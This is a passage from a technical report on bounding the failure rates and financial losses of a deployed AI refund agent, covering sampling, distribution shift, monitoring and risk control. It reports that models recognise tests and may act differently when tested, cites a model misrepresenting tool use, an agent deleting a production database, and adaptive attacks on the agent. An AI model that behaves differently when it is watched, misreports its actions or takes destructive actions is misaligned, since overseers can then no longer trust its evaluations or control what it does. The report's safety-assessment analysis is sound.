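In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because that took little compute. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key term, and its average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Angell and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could make such measurements practical for more messages.

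A 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, so a forecast that is too low 34% of the time is not a 95% upper bound. The retailer could multiply the forecast by a safety factor, but Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates that would help it choose one.

The forecasts also assume that test messages and real messages come from the same source, that attackers do not adapt, and that the line continues beyond the tested range. The last assumption fails for the odd claim that always wins a forbidden refund but that customers make in only 1 conversation in a million. A test of 1,000 messages would almost certainly miss it, and the scores of the other messages would not reveal it. For the riskiest of a million messages, the line would still forecast a 1 in 15 chance of a forbidden refund, when the true chance would more likely than not be 100%.

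Angell and colleagues make a simpler forecast without fitting a tail. If F(t) is the share of test messages with a failure probability of t or less, the chance that at least one of n new messages exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

If 1% of test messages exceed t, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new messages will too. The researchers used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, if they split the set by individual rewording, as their description suggests, nearly every "new" request had close variants in the 30%. The formula also gives a chance of zero if no test message exceeds t, however large n is, so it cannot predict a message riskier than any the tester has measured.

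### Adding up the bad answers

Nazeri and colleagues avoid both sampling error and extrapolation, but their new method gives only a lower bound. For one fixed message, they search through the answers a model could write, token by token, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, because it counts only the harmful answers found. The model's internal signals guide the search towards harmful answers. If they guide it poorly, the bound will be less useful but still correct.

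In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. At a temperature of 1.0, the lower bound on the probability of failure was about 4 in 10 million. With the same amount of computation, the Clopper-Pearson method gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The true probability could be anywhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about 120,000. The bounds also depend on the model's settings. At a temperature of 0.2, the lower bound fell to about 4 in 10¹⁹.

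A lower bound can refute a safety claim. If a vendor had claimed that the model gives a harmful answer to this request less than 1 time in 10 million, the result would prove the vendor wrong, but it would not contradict a claim of less than 1 in 10,000. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the model "cannot be certified for safety", which is true only if the certifier's limit is below the bound they found. The result also depends on their grader, a list of three chemical names, which would count an answer as harmful even if it mentioned one of them in a warning.

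No lower bound can support a safety claim. A result of zero could mean either that the model never gives a harmful answer or that the search missed the inputs that produce one.

In principle, a tester could get an upper bound by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. To show that the failure probability is below 1 in a million, the tester would have to list harmless answers whose probabilities total more than 99.9999%. This is infeasible for free text but easy if the answer is a single word. If the refund agent's decision must be either "approve" or "deny", the model's probability for "approve" is the exact chance that it approves a given request. Jones and colleagues measured answers to multiple-choice questions this way.

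A developer could therefore make the agent easier to assess by reducing its riskiest step to one word. But if the agent writes out its reasoning first, the probability of approval depends on that reasoning, and the tester has to go back to sampling. Even an exact figure would apply to only one request, so the retailer would still need a sample of requests to bound the overall failure rate.

### Kinds of fault that no test has shown

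Software testers have a way to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a kind of fault they have never seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I.J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If n₁ kinds of fault have each appeared exactly once in n independent tests, the Good-Turing estimate of that chance is

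n₁/n.

To see why, we can set one test aside and treat it as the next one. It would show a new kind of fault only if no other test showed that kind. If each test shows at most one fault, this is true of exactly n₁ of the n tests.

Suppose 5,000 independent test conversations with the refund agent reveal many kinds of fault, 40 of which appear only once. The chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is then about 40/5,000, or 0.8%. If the developers fixed every fault they had found and introduced no new ones, the agent would still fail in about 0.8% of conversations, or 8,000 a year, which could cost up to $4 million.

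The 0.8% is an estimate, not a bound, because chance could easily have produced 30 or 50 such faults instead of 40. The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts faults into kinds. A tester who treats forged receipts from two couriers as different kinds will usually count more kinds that appear only once, and so get a higher estimate.

If the tests show no faults at all, n₁ is zero and the estimate is useless. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, solves this problem for fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. He counts the parts of the program that each input reaches, much as an ecologist counts the species in a sample of insects. A program that keeps showing new behaviour may also have undiscovered bugs. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, express the relation as

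chance of a new bug ≤ chance of reaching new code ≤ expected number of new pieces of code.

Good-Turing estimates the last of these quantities, so it tends to overstate the risk, sometimes greatly. In one of Lee and Böhme's illustrations, the hundredth test reaches about a thousand new pieces of code in a long unvisited section. The estimate jumps to 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached at least one piece of code that no other test reached. Here, 3 of the 100 tests did, which gives an estimate of 3%.

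The improvement saves a lot of testing. For SQLite, a widely used database program, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes of fuzzing. A tester waiting for that level would have stopped after almost 6 hours using Good-Turing, or about 7 minutes using the new estimate. For actual bugs in four other programs, the new estimates were still roughly 40 to 350 times too high, though an overestimate is at least a safe error for someone who wants a bound.

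The approach is harder to apply to an AI agent. A language model runs largely the same code on every message, so counting the code it reaches reveals little. The retailer would have to decide which kinds of agent behaviour to count instead, such as the sequence of tools the agent calls and the policy rules it cites. But a forbidden refund might involve the same steps as a permitted one. In that case, the chance of seeing new behaviour would not be an upper limit on the chance of a new failure.

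### Testing that adapts

Good-Turing assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same source, but many fuzzing tools don't work that way. A greybox fuzzer saves any input that reaches new code and generates variations of it, so it gets better at finding bugs as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimators designed for independent tests substantially underestimate the risk, and that a tester who relies on them may need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended limit. By contrast, an earlier preliminary study in STADS found that such estimators performed well even with an adaptive fuzzer.

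Estimators designed for adaptive testing can also be far off. Lee and Böhme compared three of them on eight programs. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by about 2,600 on average. For SQLite, its estimate of the chance of reaching new code was roughly 0.05%, but the actual chance was 9.6%. The other two were too high on average, by factors of about 70 and 33.

An automated attacker targeting the refund agent adapts in the same way. Suppose the agent refuses the attacker's first 4,900 messages in a few familiar ways. The attacker then finds a wording that makes the agent skip the order number, and concentrates on variations of it. A Good-Turing estimate made at message 4,900 would be close to zero, just before the attacker's chance of success began to rise.

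Even an accurate estimate would cover only some attackers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes residual risk as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, provided the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a tool that is no more efficient.

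## Does a bound measured in testing hold once the product is in use?

The refund agent's bound of 0.1%, from 3,000 clean test conversations, applies to the mix of conversations that the testers used, called the test distribution Q. Customers bring a different mix, the deployment distribution P. As before, let h(x) be the probability that input x produces a failure. The clean test bounds the average of h over Q. As Kaur points out, it does not bound the average over P, because the failures could all come from inputs that are almost absent from Q but make up nearly all of P.

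A milder mismatch can still be expensive. Suppose the agent always refunds gift cards, which the policy forbids, but no test conversation mentioned one. If 2% of customers ask for such a refund, the agent makes 20,000 forbidden refunds a year, costing up to $10 million. The testers' figure of 0.1% would still be correct for the conversations they sampled.

### Two assumptions that link testing to use

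To carry the bound over, the retailer has to assume something about how far P and Q differ. One option is to limit the ratio between them. If no input is more than w times as common in use as in testing, each failing input adds at most w times as much to the failure rate, so

failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in testing.

For example, if Spanish conversations make up 5% of the tests and 20% of real use, and the mix of conversations within each language is the same in both, then w is 4 and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.4%.

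The other option uses the total variation distance, γ, which is the largest difference between the shares that P and Q give to any set of inputs. In the worst case, the whole difference consists of failures, so

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + γ.

With γ = 1%, the bound of 0.1% becomes 1.1%, and the refund agent's highest expected yearly loss rises from $500,000 to $5.5 million. More testing can shrink the 0.1% but not the 1%.

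Neither link is always better. In the Spanish example, γ is 15% and gives a useless bound of 15.1%, while w gives 0.4%. But no finite w covers gift cards, because they never appeared in the tests. The retailer can combine the two by applying w to most conversations and counting the rest as failures. If w = 4 holds for all but 0.1% of real conversations, the test bound of 0.1% becomes 4 × 0.1% + 0.1%, or 0.5%.

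Estimating w or γ is hard because almost every conversation is unique. The retailer can group conversations by language, product and type of request, then compare each group's share of the tests with its share of real use. This assumes that conversations within a group are alike, but a group labelled "late returns" could contain an unusual claim that always gets a refund. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change the probability of a failure by orders of magnitude.

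To estimate γ, the retailer could train a classifier to tell test conversations from real ones. The share of test conversations it labels "test", minus the share of real conversations it labels "test", is a lower limit on γ. A better classifier might find a larger difference, so this method can show that the link is weak but not that it is strong.

Published figures suggest that the link is often very weak. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ones. The gap between these rates puts γ at 93% or more, so adding γ to the bound from testing would give a bound of at least 93% on the failure rate in use. This is too high to be useful, but it doesn't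 mean that the failure rate itself is high. The tests included coding tasks and competition mathematics, which weren't designed to resemble ordinary chat.

Kaur compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. On a measure of shared meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. The benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but the similarity scores can't be converted into values of w or γ.

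The comparison also doesn't cover real attack traffic. A benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

### Sampling real conversations

For ordinary use, the best-supported bound comes from sampling conversations from the product in use. If the retailer draws 3,000 of last month's conversations at random and a reliable grader finds no forbidden refunds, the retailer can conclude with 95% confidence that last month's failure rate was below 0.1%. This requires no assumption about w or γ. It does require a random sample, so grading only the conversations that led to complaints would not give a valid bound.

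This works only after launch. Williams and colleagues developed a substitute that can be used before a model is released, which they call deployment simulation. They take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then count the failures.

The researchers compared such forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates they later measured in real use, across 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences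 between the simulated software and the real system, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a retailer would most want to know about such large changes.

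A record like this can turn a forecast into a rough bound. If the error in a new category is of the same kind as the errors in those 20, there is at most a 1 in 21 chance that it exceeds the largest of them. Multiplying a new forecast by 21 would therefore give an upper bound at about 95% confidence. For example, a forecast of 0.1% would become a bound of 2.1%. A retailer can't use OpenAI's factor for a different product, but it could build its own record over several releases.

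Even with a random sample of real conversations, the grader may not see harm that appears later, such as a customer keeping both the refund and the goods. The sample can also miss rare attacks. The 0.1% bound would still be true, but the retailer wouldn't learn that someone had found a method worth repeating.

Privacy limits can exclude whole groups of conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and API traffic, as well as conversations with file attachments, which they excluded for technical reasons. For the refund agent, excluding attachments would remove every forged receipt that arrives as a file. If the retailer can't sample 10% of its conversations, a bound of 0.1% on the rest gives an overall bound of 10.09%, unless the retailer assumes something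 about the missing tenth.

Outside auditors usually can't see a company's logs. Williams and colleagues tried their method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI data. That is surprisingly accurate for old conversations, but they tested this approach only on chat, and WildChat's conversations themselves came from users of OpenAI's models.

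### Changes after launch

A sample of real use represents only the period it came from, because new customers, seasons and products change the mix of inputs. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those deployments, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

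A bound measured in testing is even less likely to hold after the product gains new tools. If the retailer lets the refund agent issue store credit, the agent can fail in ways that could not have occurred in any earlier conversation.

Updates to the model cause a different problem, because w and γ describe only inputs. Both links assume that h stays the same, meaning that the agent is as likely to fail on a given message as it was in testing. A retailer that rents its model may not know when the vendor changes the model or its hidden instructions under the same product name. After such a change, the old bound describes an agent that is no longer in use, even if the customers haven't changed.

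Attackers deliberately shift the mix towards the inputs on which h is highest. If attacks made up 1 in 1,000 test conversations and grow to 1 in 10 real ones, w is 100 and a bound of 0.1% becomes 10%. That calculation covers only the kinds of attack included in the test. An attacker can also wait until the assessment is over, as Singh showed, so some observation has to continue after launch.

### Models that recognise a test

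Even with the same inputs and the same model, h can differ between testing and use if the model detects that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines the evaluation differential as the gap between a model's behaviour on a task in a recognised test and its behaviour on the same task in what appears to be real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was asked to classify 746 records as one or the other. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The table also includes 2025 results that the paper reviews and one result from Williams and colleagues.

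| Year | Models | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tests for scheming in which its reasoning mentioned being evaluated | up to a third |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stated awareness of tests, over the course of training | rose from 20% to 80% |
| 2025 | Nine models | AUROC | up to 0.83, or 0.95 on agent tasks |
| 2026 | Twelve models | AUROC | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Reasoning that mentioned an alignment test | 26.8% in tests for scheming, 0.018% in real use |

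The two AUROC results come from different sets of records, so they don't show a trend. Within the 2026 study, however, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may still behave the same way in one. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, offers some evidence on behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If it suspected every test and never suspected real use, a rate of 24% measured in testing would have to be multiplied by about 1.6 to give the rate in use. But the dangers may have been more obvious in the episodes where it suspected a test, which could also explain the difference. In one episode, the model noted that refusing might be the "correct"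 behaviour in a simulated test, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

Experiments that alter a model's internal signals are better evidence of cause and effect. Li and colleagues cite several in which safety-related behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or removed the signals associated with being tested. OpenAI also says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. None of this gives the retailer a general factor for correcting the failure rate measured in testing, because a model that never failed when it recognised a test could have any failure rate in use.

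Beam's developers found that the model mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in real traffic, except in their jailbreak evaluation. Their *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. Checking what a model writes can therefore reveal that it is aware of a test, but can't rule that out.

The better remedy is to make tests hard to recognise. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of them as tests, about the same rate as for real use. Replaying conversations should work for the refund agent, because its forbidden refunds arise in ordinary conversations that a tester can copy. Tests for severe risks are harder to disguise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models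 probably don't yet perform, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

### Keeping a bound up to date

A bound meant to last must be tied to a stated product version. For the refund agent, that version includes the model, its instructions, its tools and the rules that limit its refunds. If the vendor can't promise to announce changes to any of these, the retailer can't know whether the bound still applies.

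The bound also needs an expiry date, which limits how long an unnoticed change can continue. The date depends on how much the retailer can afford to lose. If the failure rate rose to 1% on the day after the test, the expected loss would be up to about $13,700 a day, or $1.2 million over 90 days.

Events such as a new model, a new tool or a newly published attack that works on similar agents should trigger a new test before that date. So should the failure of any assumption behind the bound. For example, a retailer that relied on w = 4 for Spanish conversations should test again once those conversations exceed 20% of its traffic.

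Monitoring can catch changes that nobody announced. Many input changes are harmless, so an alarm that sounds at every change would sound too often. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes an alarm that responds only to a significant rise in the failure rate. This method limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the operator checks.

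Such an alarm needs graded conversations, and human grades are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines a few human grades with many from an AI model, and uses the human grades to correct the AI's bias. In one experiment, a question-answering model began to receive questions that were too hard for it. At each step the monitor received one human-graded answer and 15 others. The error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, a modest improvement on step 530 with human grades alone. The default settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm.

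Their monitor tracks the average error rate since launch, so it reacts slowly to a late change. If the refund agent's failure rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% after 500,000 conversations, the average would take another 500,000 conversations to reach 0.15%.

A CUSUM chart, a standard quality-control tool, reacts faster because it discounts a long good record. To watch for a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, the retailer keeps a score that starts at zero. Each failure adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because a failure is twice as likely at the higher rate. Each clean conversation subtracts 0.001, but the score never goes below zero. If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 5.5, an unchanged agent causes a false alarm about once in a million graded conversations. After a doubling, the alarm takes about 12,300 graded conversations on average to sound.

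| Conversations graded | Average time to alarm | Extra forbidden refunds by then | Extra loss, at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 to 5 days | about 12 | about $6,000 |
| One in ten | about 45 days | about 123 | about $61,500 |

The threshold of 5.5 comes from a calculation specific to these two rates. *E-detectors* (2022) extends this kind of chart to cases where much less is known about the data, and still guarantees the average gap between false alarms. The simplest threshold with that guarantee is the logarithm of the desired gap, or 13.8 for a million conversations. At that threshold, the refund agent's alarm would take about 34,000 graded conversations to go off, though according to the paper a much lower threshold can be enough.

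Better statistics can't remove the delay altogether. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the shortest possible delay depends on how different the old and new behaviour are, and two very low failure rates are hard to tell apart. If one false alarm per million conversations is acceptable, detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 67,000 graded conversations. That is more than three weeks of the refund agent's traffic, even if the retailer grades all of it.

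A monitor that raises no alarm doesn't renew the bound, because the monitor limits false alarms but not missed changes. A rise from 0.1% to 0.12% could go unnoticed for a long time. When the bound expires, the retailer has to draw and grade a new random sample.

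## How does a bound on failures become a bound on loss?

Suppose the retailer has sampled 3,000 real conversations, found no forbidden refunds, and can say with 95% confidence that the refund agent fails in at most 0.1% of conversations. With 1,000,000 conversations a year and a loss ceiling of $500, the expected yearly loss is at most

1,000,000 × 0.001 × $500 = $500,000.

A bad year would cost only slightly more. If failures are independent, a failure rate of 0.1% produces an average of 1,000 failures a year, and the chance of more than 1,074 is below 1%. The retailer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the chance of losing more than $537,000 in a year is at most 1%.

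That claim depends on no failure costing more than $500 and on failures being independent, and neither can be established from the 3,000 conversations. Without a ceiling on the cost of a failure, the tests put no useful limit on the expected loss. The 1-in-100 loss could be more than ninety times higher if failures are not independent.

### When one failure can cost $10 million

Suppose the retailer also lets the agent write to its order database, where the worst mistake would delete all the records and cost $10 million. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insurance claims for losses caused by AI, cites reports of a coding agent that wiped the production database of the company PocketOS in under ten seconds.

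The 3,000 conversations included no deletions, so the upper bound on the deletion rate is also 0.1%. Multiplying as before gives an expected loss of up to $10 billion a year. The retailer wouldn't lose that much, because it would switch off the agent after the first deletion. But at a rate of 0.1%, there is a 94% chance of a deletion on the first day. The retailer can conclude only that it won't lose more than the $10 million the database is worth, which it knew before testing.

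To bring the expected loss back down to $500,000, the retailer would have to show that the agent deletes the database in at most 1 conversation in 20 million. That takes almost 60 million clean conversations, or 60 years of the agent's traffic.

### Why a mean loss needs a ceiling

Even 60 million conversations are not enough to bound the average loss if nobody can say how large a loss could be. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no method can give a confidence interval for a mean that is both valid for every distribution and informative. In the precise version given in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a 95% interval that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean must contain any given number at least 95% of the time. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence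 of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, applies the theorem to upper bounds on quantities that cannot be negative, such as losses.

A rare, huge loss can be missing from any sample. Suppose one agent never causes a loss, and a second agent is identical except that it causes a loss of M dollars in 1 conversation in a million. A test of 3,000 conversations has a 99.7% chance of producing the same record for both agents.

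The second agent's mean loss is M/1,000,000 per conversation. A valid method must give a bound at least that high in 95% of its tests of the second agent. Because the two agents' records are almost always the same, the method must also give a bound that high in nearly 95% of its tests of the harmless agent. This is true for every M, so no finite bound is high enough.

Some other assumption could replace the ceiling. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists methods that rely on a known upper limit, control of the variance, or a condition on how quickly large values become rare. But the tests can't confirm the last two, because the sample used to check them would not contain the loss of M. A ceiling is more reliable because engineers can enforce it.

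The control must be outside the model. A payment system that rejects every refund above $500 sets a ceiling, but an instruction to the agent not to exceed $500 does not, because the agent might ignore it. The control must also cover every way of losing money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, mentions an Air Canada customer service chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. If the refund agent did the same, the retailer might owe customers money that its payment system had never approved. An insurance limit caps what the insurer pays, not the total loss, and the retailer bears the rest.

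### Bounding the mean of a limited loss

With a ceiling in place, there are several ways to calculate a bound on the mean loss, and they give very different answers. The best-known is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent losses between 0 and B, with an observed average of x̄ and an allowed chance of error δ, the mean is at most

x̄ + B × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 3,000 conversations without a loss, a ceiling of $500 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound is $11.17 per conversation, or about $11 million a year. Multiplying the failure-rate bound by the ceiling gives $0.50 per conversation from the same data. Hoeffding's bound is much higher because it allows for losses that vary as much as the ceiling permits, even when the observed losses hardly vary.

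Bounding the failure rate also has a weakness, because it treats every failure as a $500 loss. If the 3,000 conversations included 30 forbidden refunds of $20 each, the observed loss would be $0.20 per conversation, but the failure-rate method would give a bound of $6.77.

Variance-sensitive methods use the amounts as well. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound, from 2009, is

x̄ + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

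where V is the sample variance. The ceiling B appears only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to n instead of its square root.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) covers methods that use bets to let a tester check results at any time. To test whether the mean loss could be as high as m, a tester can start with $1 and multiply it after each conversation by (B − x)/(B − m), where x is that conversation's loss. As with the earlier bets, the tester can rule out every m for which the money ever reaches $20.

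| Method | Bound per conversation, no losses | Bound per conversation, 30 losses of $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | $11.17 | $11.37 |
| Failure-rate bound × $500 | $0.50 | $6.77 |
| Empirical Bernstein | $1.44 | $1.73 |
| Betting, as above | $0.50 | $0.70 |

The betting method does best here, but in this version one loss of the full $500 reduces the tester's money to zero, so later conversations can't improve the bound. If that loss came in the first conversation, the bound would stay at $500, and if it came after 300 clean ones, the bound would stay at $4.97. If that were the only loss, the failure-rate method would give $0.79 in both cases. A tester who expects a few full losses should make smaller bets. *STaR-Bets* (2025) shows that Hoeffding's bound is also a betting strategy, one that keeps staking a constant amount even after it has won enough. Adjusting each bet to the money still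 needed and the trials left never gives a worse result. The tester has to choose a method before seeing the data, because choosing the lowest of four bounds afterwards would raise the chance of error.

### Tuning the agent to a loss limit

A retailer can also adjust its product until it meets a loss limit. Suppose the refund agent gives every refund a suspicion score, and a person reviews any refund that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold reduces losses but gives reviewers more work. The retailer wants the highest threshold that keeps the expected loss within, say, $0.50 per conversation.

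*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes one way to find it. The retailer takes n past conversations and works out what each would have lost at every threshold. It then chooses the least strict threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R is the average loss in those conversations at that threshold, B is the ceiling and α is the limit. The second term treats the next conversation as if it will cost the full $500. If the average over all n + 1 conversations is still within the limit, and the next conversation is no more likely than the others to be a costly one, its expected loss is within the limit too.

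With 2,999 past conversations, the second term is about $0.17, so the sample can contain up to $1,000 of losses, or two forbidden refunds of $500. If the ceiling were $10 million, the second term alone would exceed $0.50 until the retailer had about 20 million conversations.

The guarantee is weaker than a confidence bound because it limits only the average loss over all the samples the retailer might have drawn. Suppose the retailer has only 999 past conversations, the fewest that can satisfy the formula. It can either review every refund, which eliminates losses from forbidden refunds, or use a threshold at which the agent's true failure rate is 0.2% of conversations. The sample contains no failures 13.5% of the time. In those cases the retailer adopts the threshold and loses an average of $1 per conversation, twice the limit. The guarantee still holds because the average over all samples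 is only about $0.14 per conversation.

*Conformal Risk Control* also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Without this assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the ceiling, however low the limit. A stricter threshold could increase the refund agent's loss if it sent so many refunds for review that tired reviewers approved everything. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair that, at each threshold, counts each conversation at the worst loss it would have had at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee requires stability rather than a loss that never increases with strictness. Stability means that adding one more conversation to the sample has little effect on the choice of threshold.

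*Learn then Test* (2021) gives a stronger guarantee: at a stated confidence level, the chosen threshold itself has an expected loss within the limit. The retailer treats each threshold as a separate product to certify. It assumes that the threshold's expected loss exceeds the limit, and certifies the threshold only if the data would be sufficiently unlikely under that assumption. The method works even if a stricter threshold isn't always safer. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that methods of this kind control the risk however good or bad the underlying model is.

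| | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss is within the limit | on average over possible samples | for the chosen threshold, with 95% confidence |
| Fewest clean conversations for a limit of $0.50 | 999 | 2,995 |
| Stricter thresholds must never raise the loss | yes | no |

The 2,995 conversations are enough if the retailer starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first one that fails. If it wants to test ten thresholds in any order, it can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, and each then needs 5,296 clean conversations. PROSAC needed no such division because the attacker chose the setting and the model had to pass at all of them. The retailer chooses among the thresholds that pass, so each extra one it tests adds a chance that a threshold that is too risky will pass by luck.

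Zhao and colleagues used similar logic to approve or reject gates for a language-model agent, with a limit on the harm rate instead of a dollar limit.

### Faults that affect every customer at once

A ceiling limits the cost of one failure but not the number of failures in a bad year. The refund agent uses the same model, instructions and payment tool in every conversation, so a fault in any of them can affect thousands of customers, a problem engineers call common-cause failure.

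Even slight dependence between failures can make a bad year much worse. Suppose the failure rate averages 0.1% but varies from year to year according to an exponential distribution, so that most years are better than average and a few are much worse. The correlation between failures in two conversations in the same year is then about 0.001, which is too small to notice in an ordinary test. But in 1 year out of 100, the agent makes more than about 4,600 forbidden refunds.

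By Markov's inequality, the chance that a year's loss reaches some amount is at most the expected loss divided by that amount, whatever the dependence. With an expected loss of $500,000, the 1-in-100 loss can't exceed $50 million, but the 1-in-1,000 loss could be $500 million, the worst possible. In each row of the table, the agent makes 1,000 forbidden refunds in an average year.

| How failures occur | Loss exceeded in at most 1 year in 100 |
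|---|---|
| Independently | $537,000 |
| At a rate that varies from year to year, as above | $2.3 million |
| Through one fault, present in 1 year out of 50, that affects 5% of conversations | $25 million |
| In the worst possible pattern | $50 million |

These figures assume that the retailer knows the average over good and bad years. A week of testing cannot establish that average, because a shared fault may be absent all week. For faults of this kind, all 3,000 conversations count as one trial. If model updates introduce these faults, each update is a trial, and 20 updates without a fault still leave an upper bound of 14% on the chance that the next update introduces one.

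Having more customers doesn't help either if one fault can affect them all. Suppose a vendor supplies the same agent to 1,000 such retailers. If failures are independent, they average out, and the 1-in-100 loss is about $501 million, barely above the expected $500 million. But if the fault that occurs in 1 year out of 50 affects all the retailers together, the 1-in-100 loss is $25 billion.

A limit on total daily refunds gives better protection. Suppose permitted refunds rarely exceed $20,000 a day. A payment system that blocks all refunds after the first $25,000 each day reduces the worst possible yearly loss from $500 million to about $9.1 million. Like the $500 ceiling, this limit holds regardless of the test results.

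The 1-in-100 loss in these examples is the 99% value-at-risk. The conditional value-at-risk, or expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. If the refund agent's failures are independent, it is $542,000, only slightly more than the value-at-risk of $537,000.

A retailer that adds up the values-at-risk of several risks can miss a loss, but the sum of their expected shortfalls is never less than the expected shortfall of all the risks together. Suppose it runs two agents, each with its own fault that costs $10 million in 1 year out of 150. Each agent's value-at-risk is zero, but at least one fault occurs in about 1 year out of 75, so the value-at-risk for both together is $10 million. The expected shortfall is about $6.7 million for each agent and about $10 million for both together.

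Value-at-risk is easier to bound from data because it needs no ceiling on losses. The largest yearly loss in 299 independent years is an upper bound on the 1-in-100 loss at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic that bounds a failure rate at 1% after 299 trials without a failure. Expected shortfall is a mean, so Bahadur and Savage's theorem applies to it. No AI product has 299 years of records, so in practice both figures depend on assumptions about how losses arise.

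### Risk models built on expert estimates

When there are neither enough records nor a ceiling, analysts can ask experts to supply the missing numbers. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed a detailed way to do this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a risk down into scenarios and calculate each as

frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

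For fraud against the refund agent, experts might estimate that 200 fraudsters make 50 attempts each per year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs $500. The expected loss is then $100,000 a year.

Experts are unsure of such numbers, so each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The analysts fit a probability distribution to each set of answers. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Repeating this thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of expected yearly losses.

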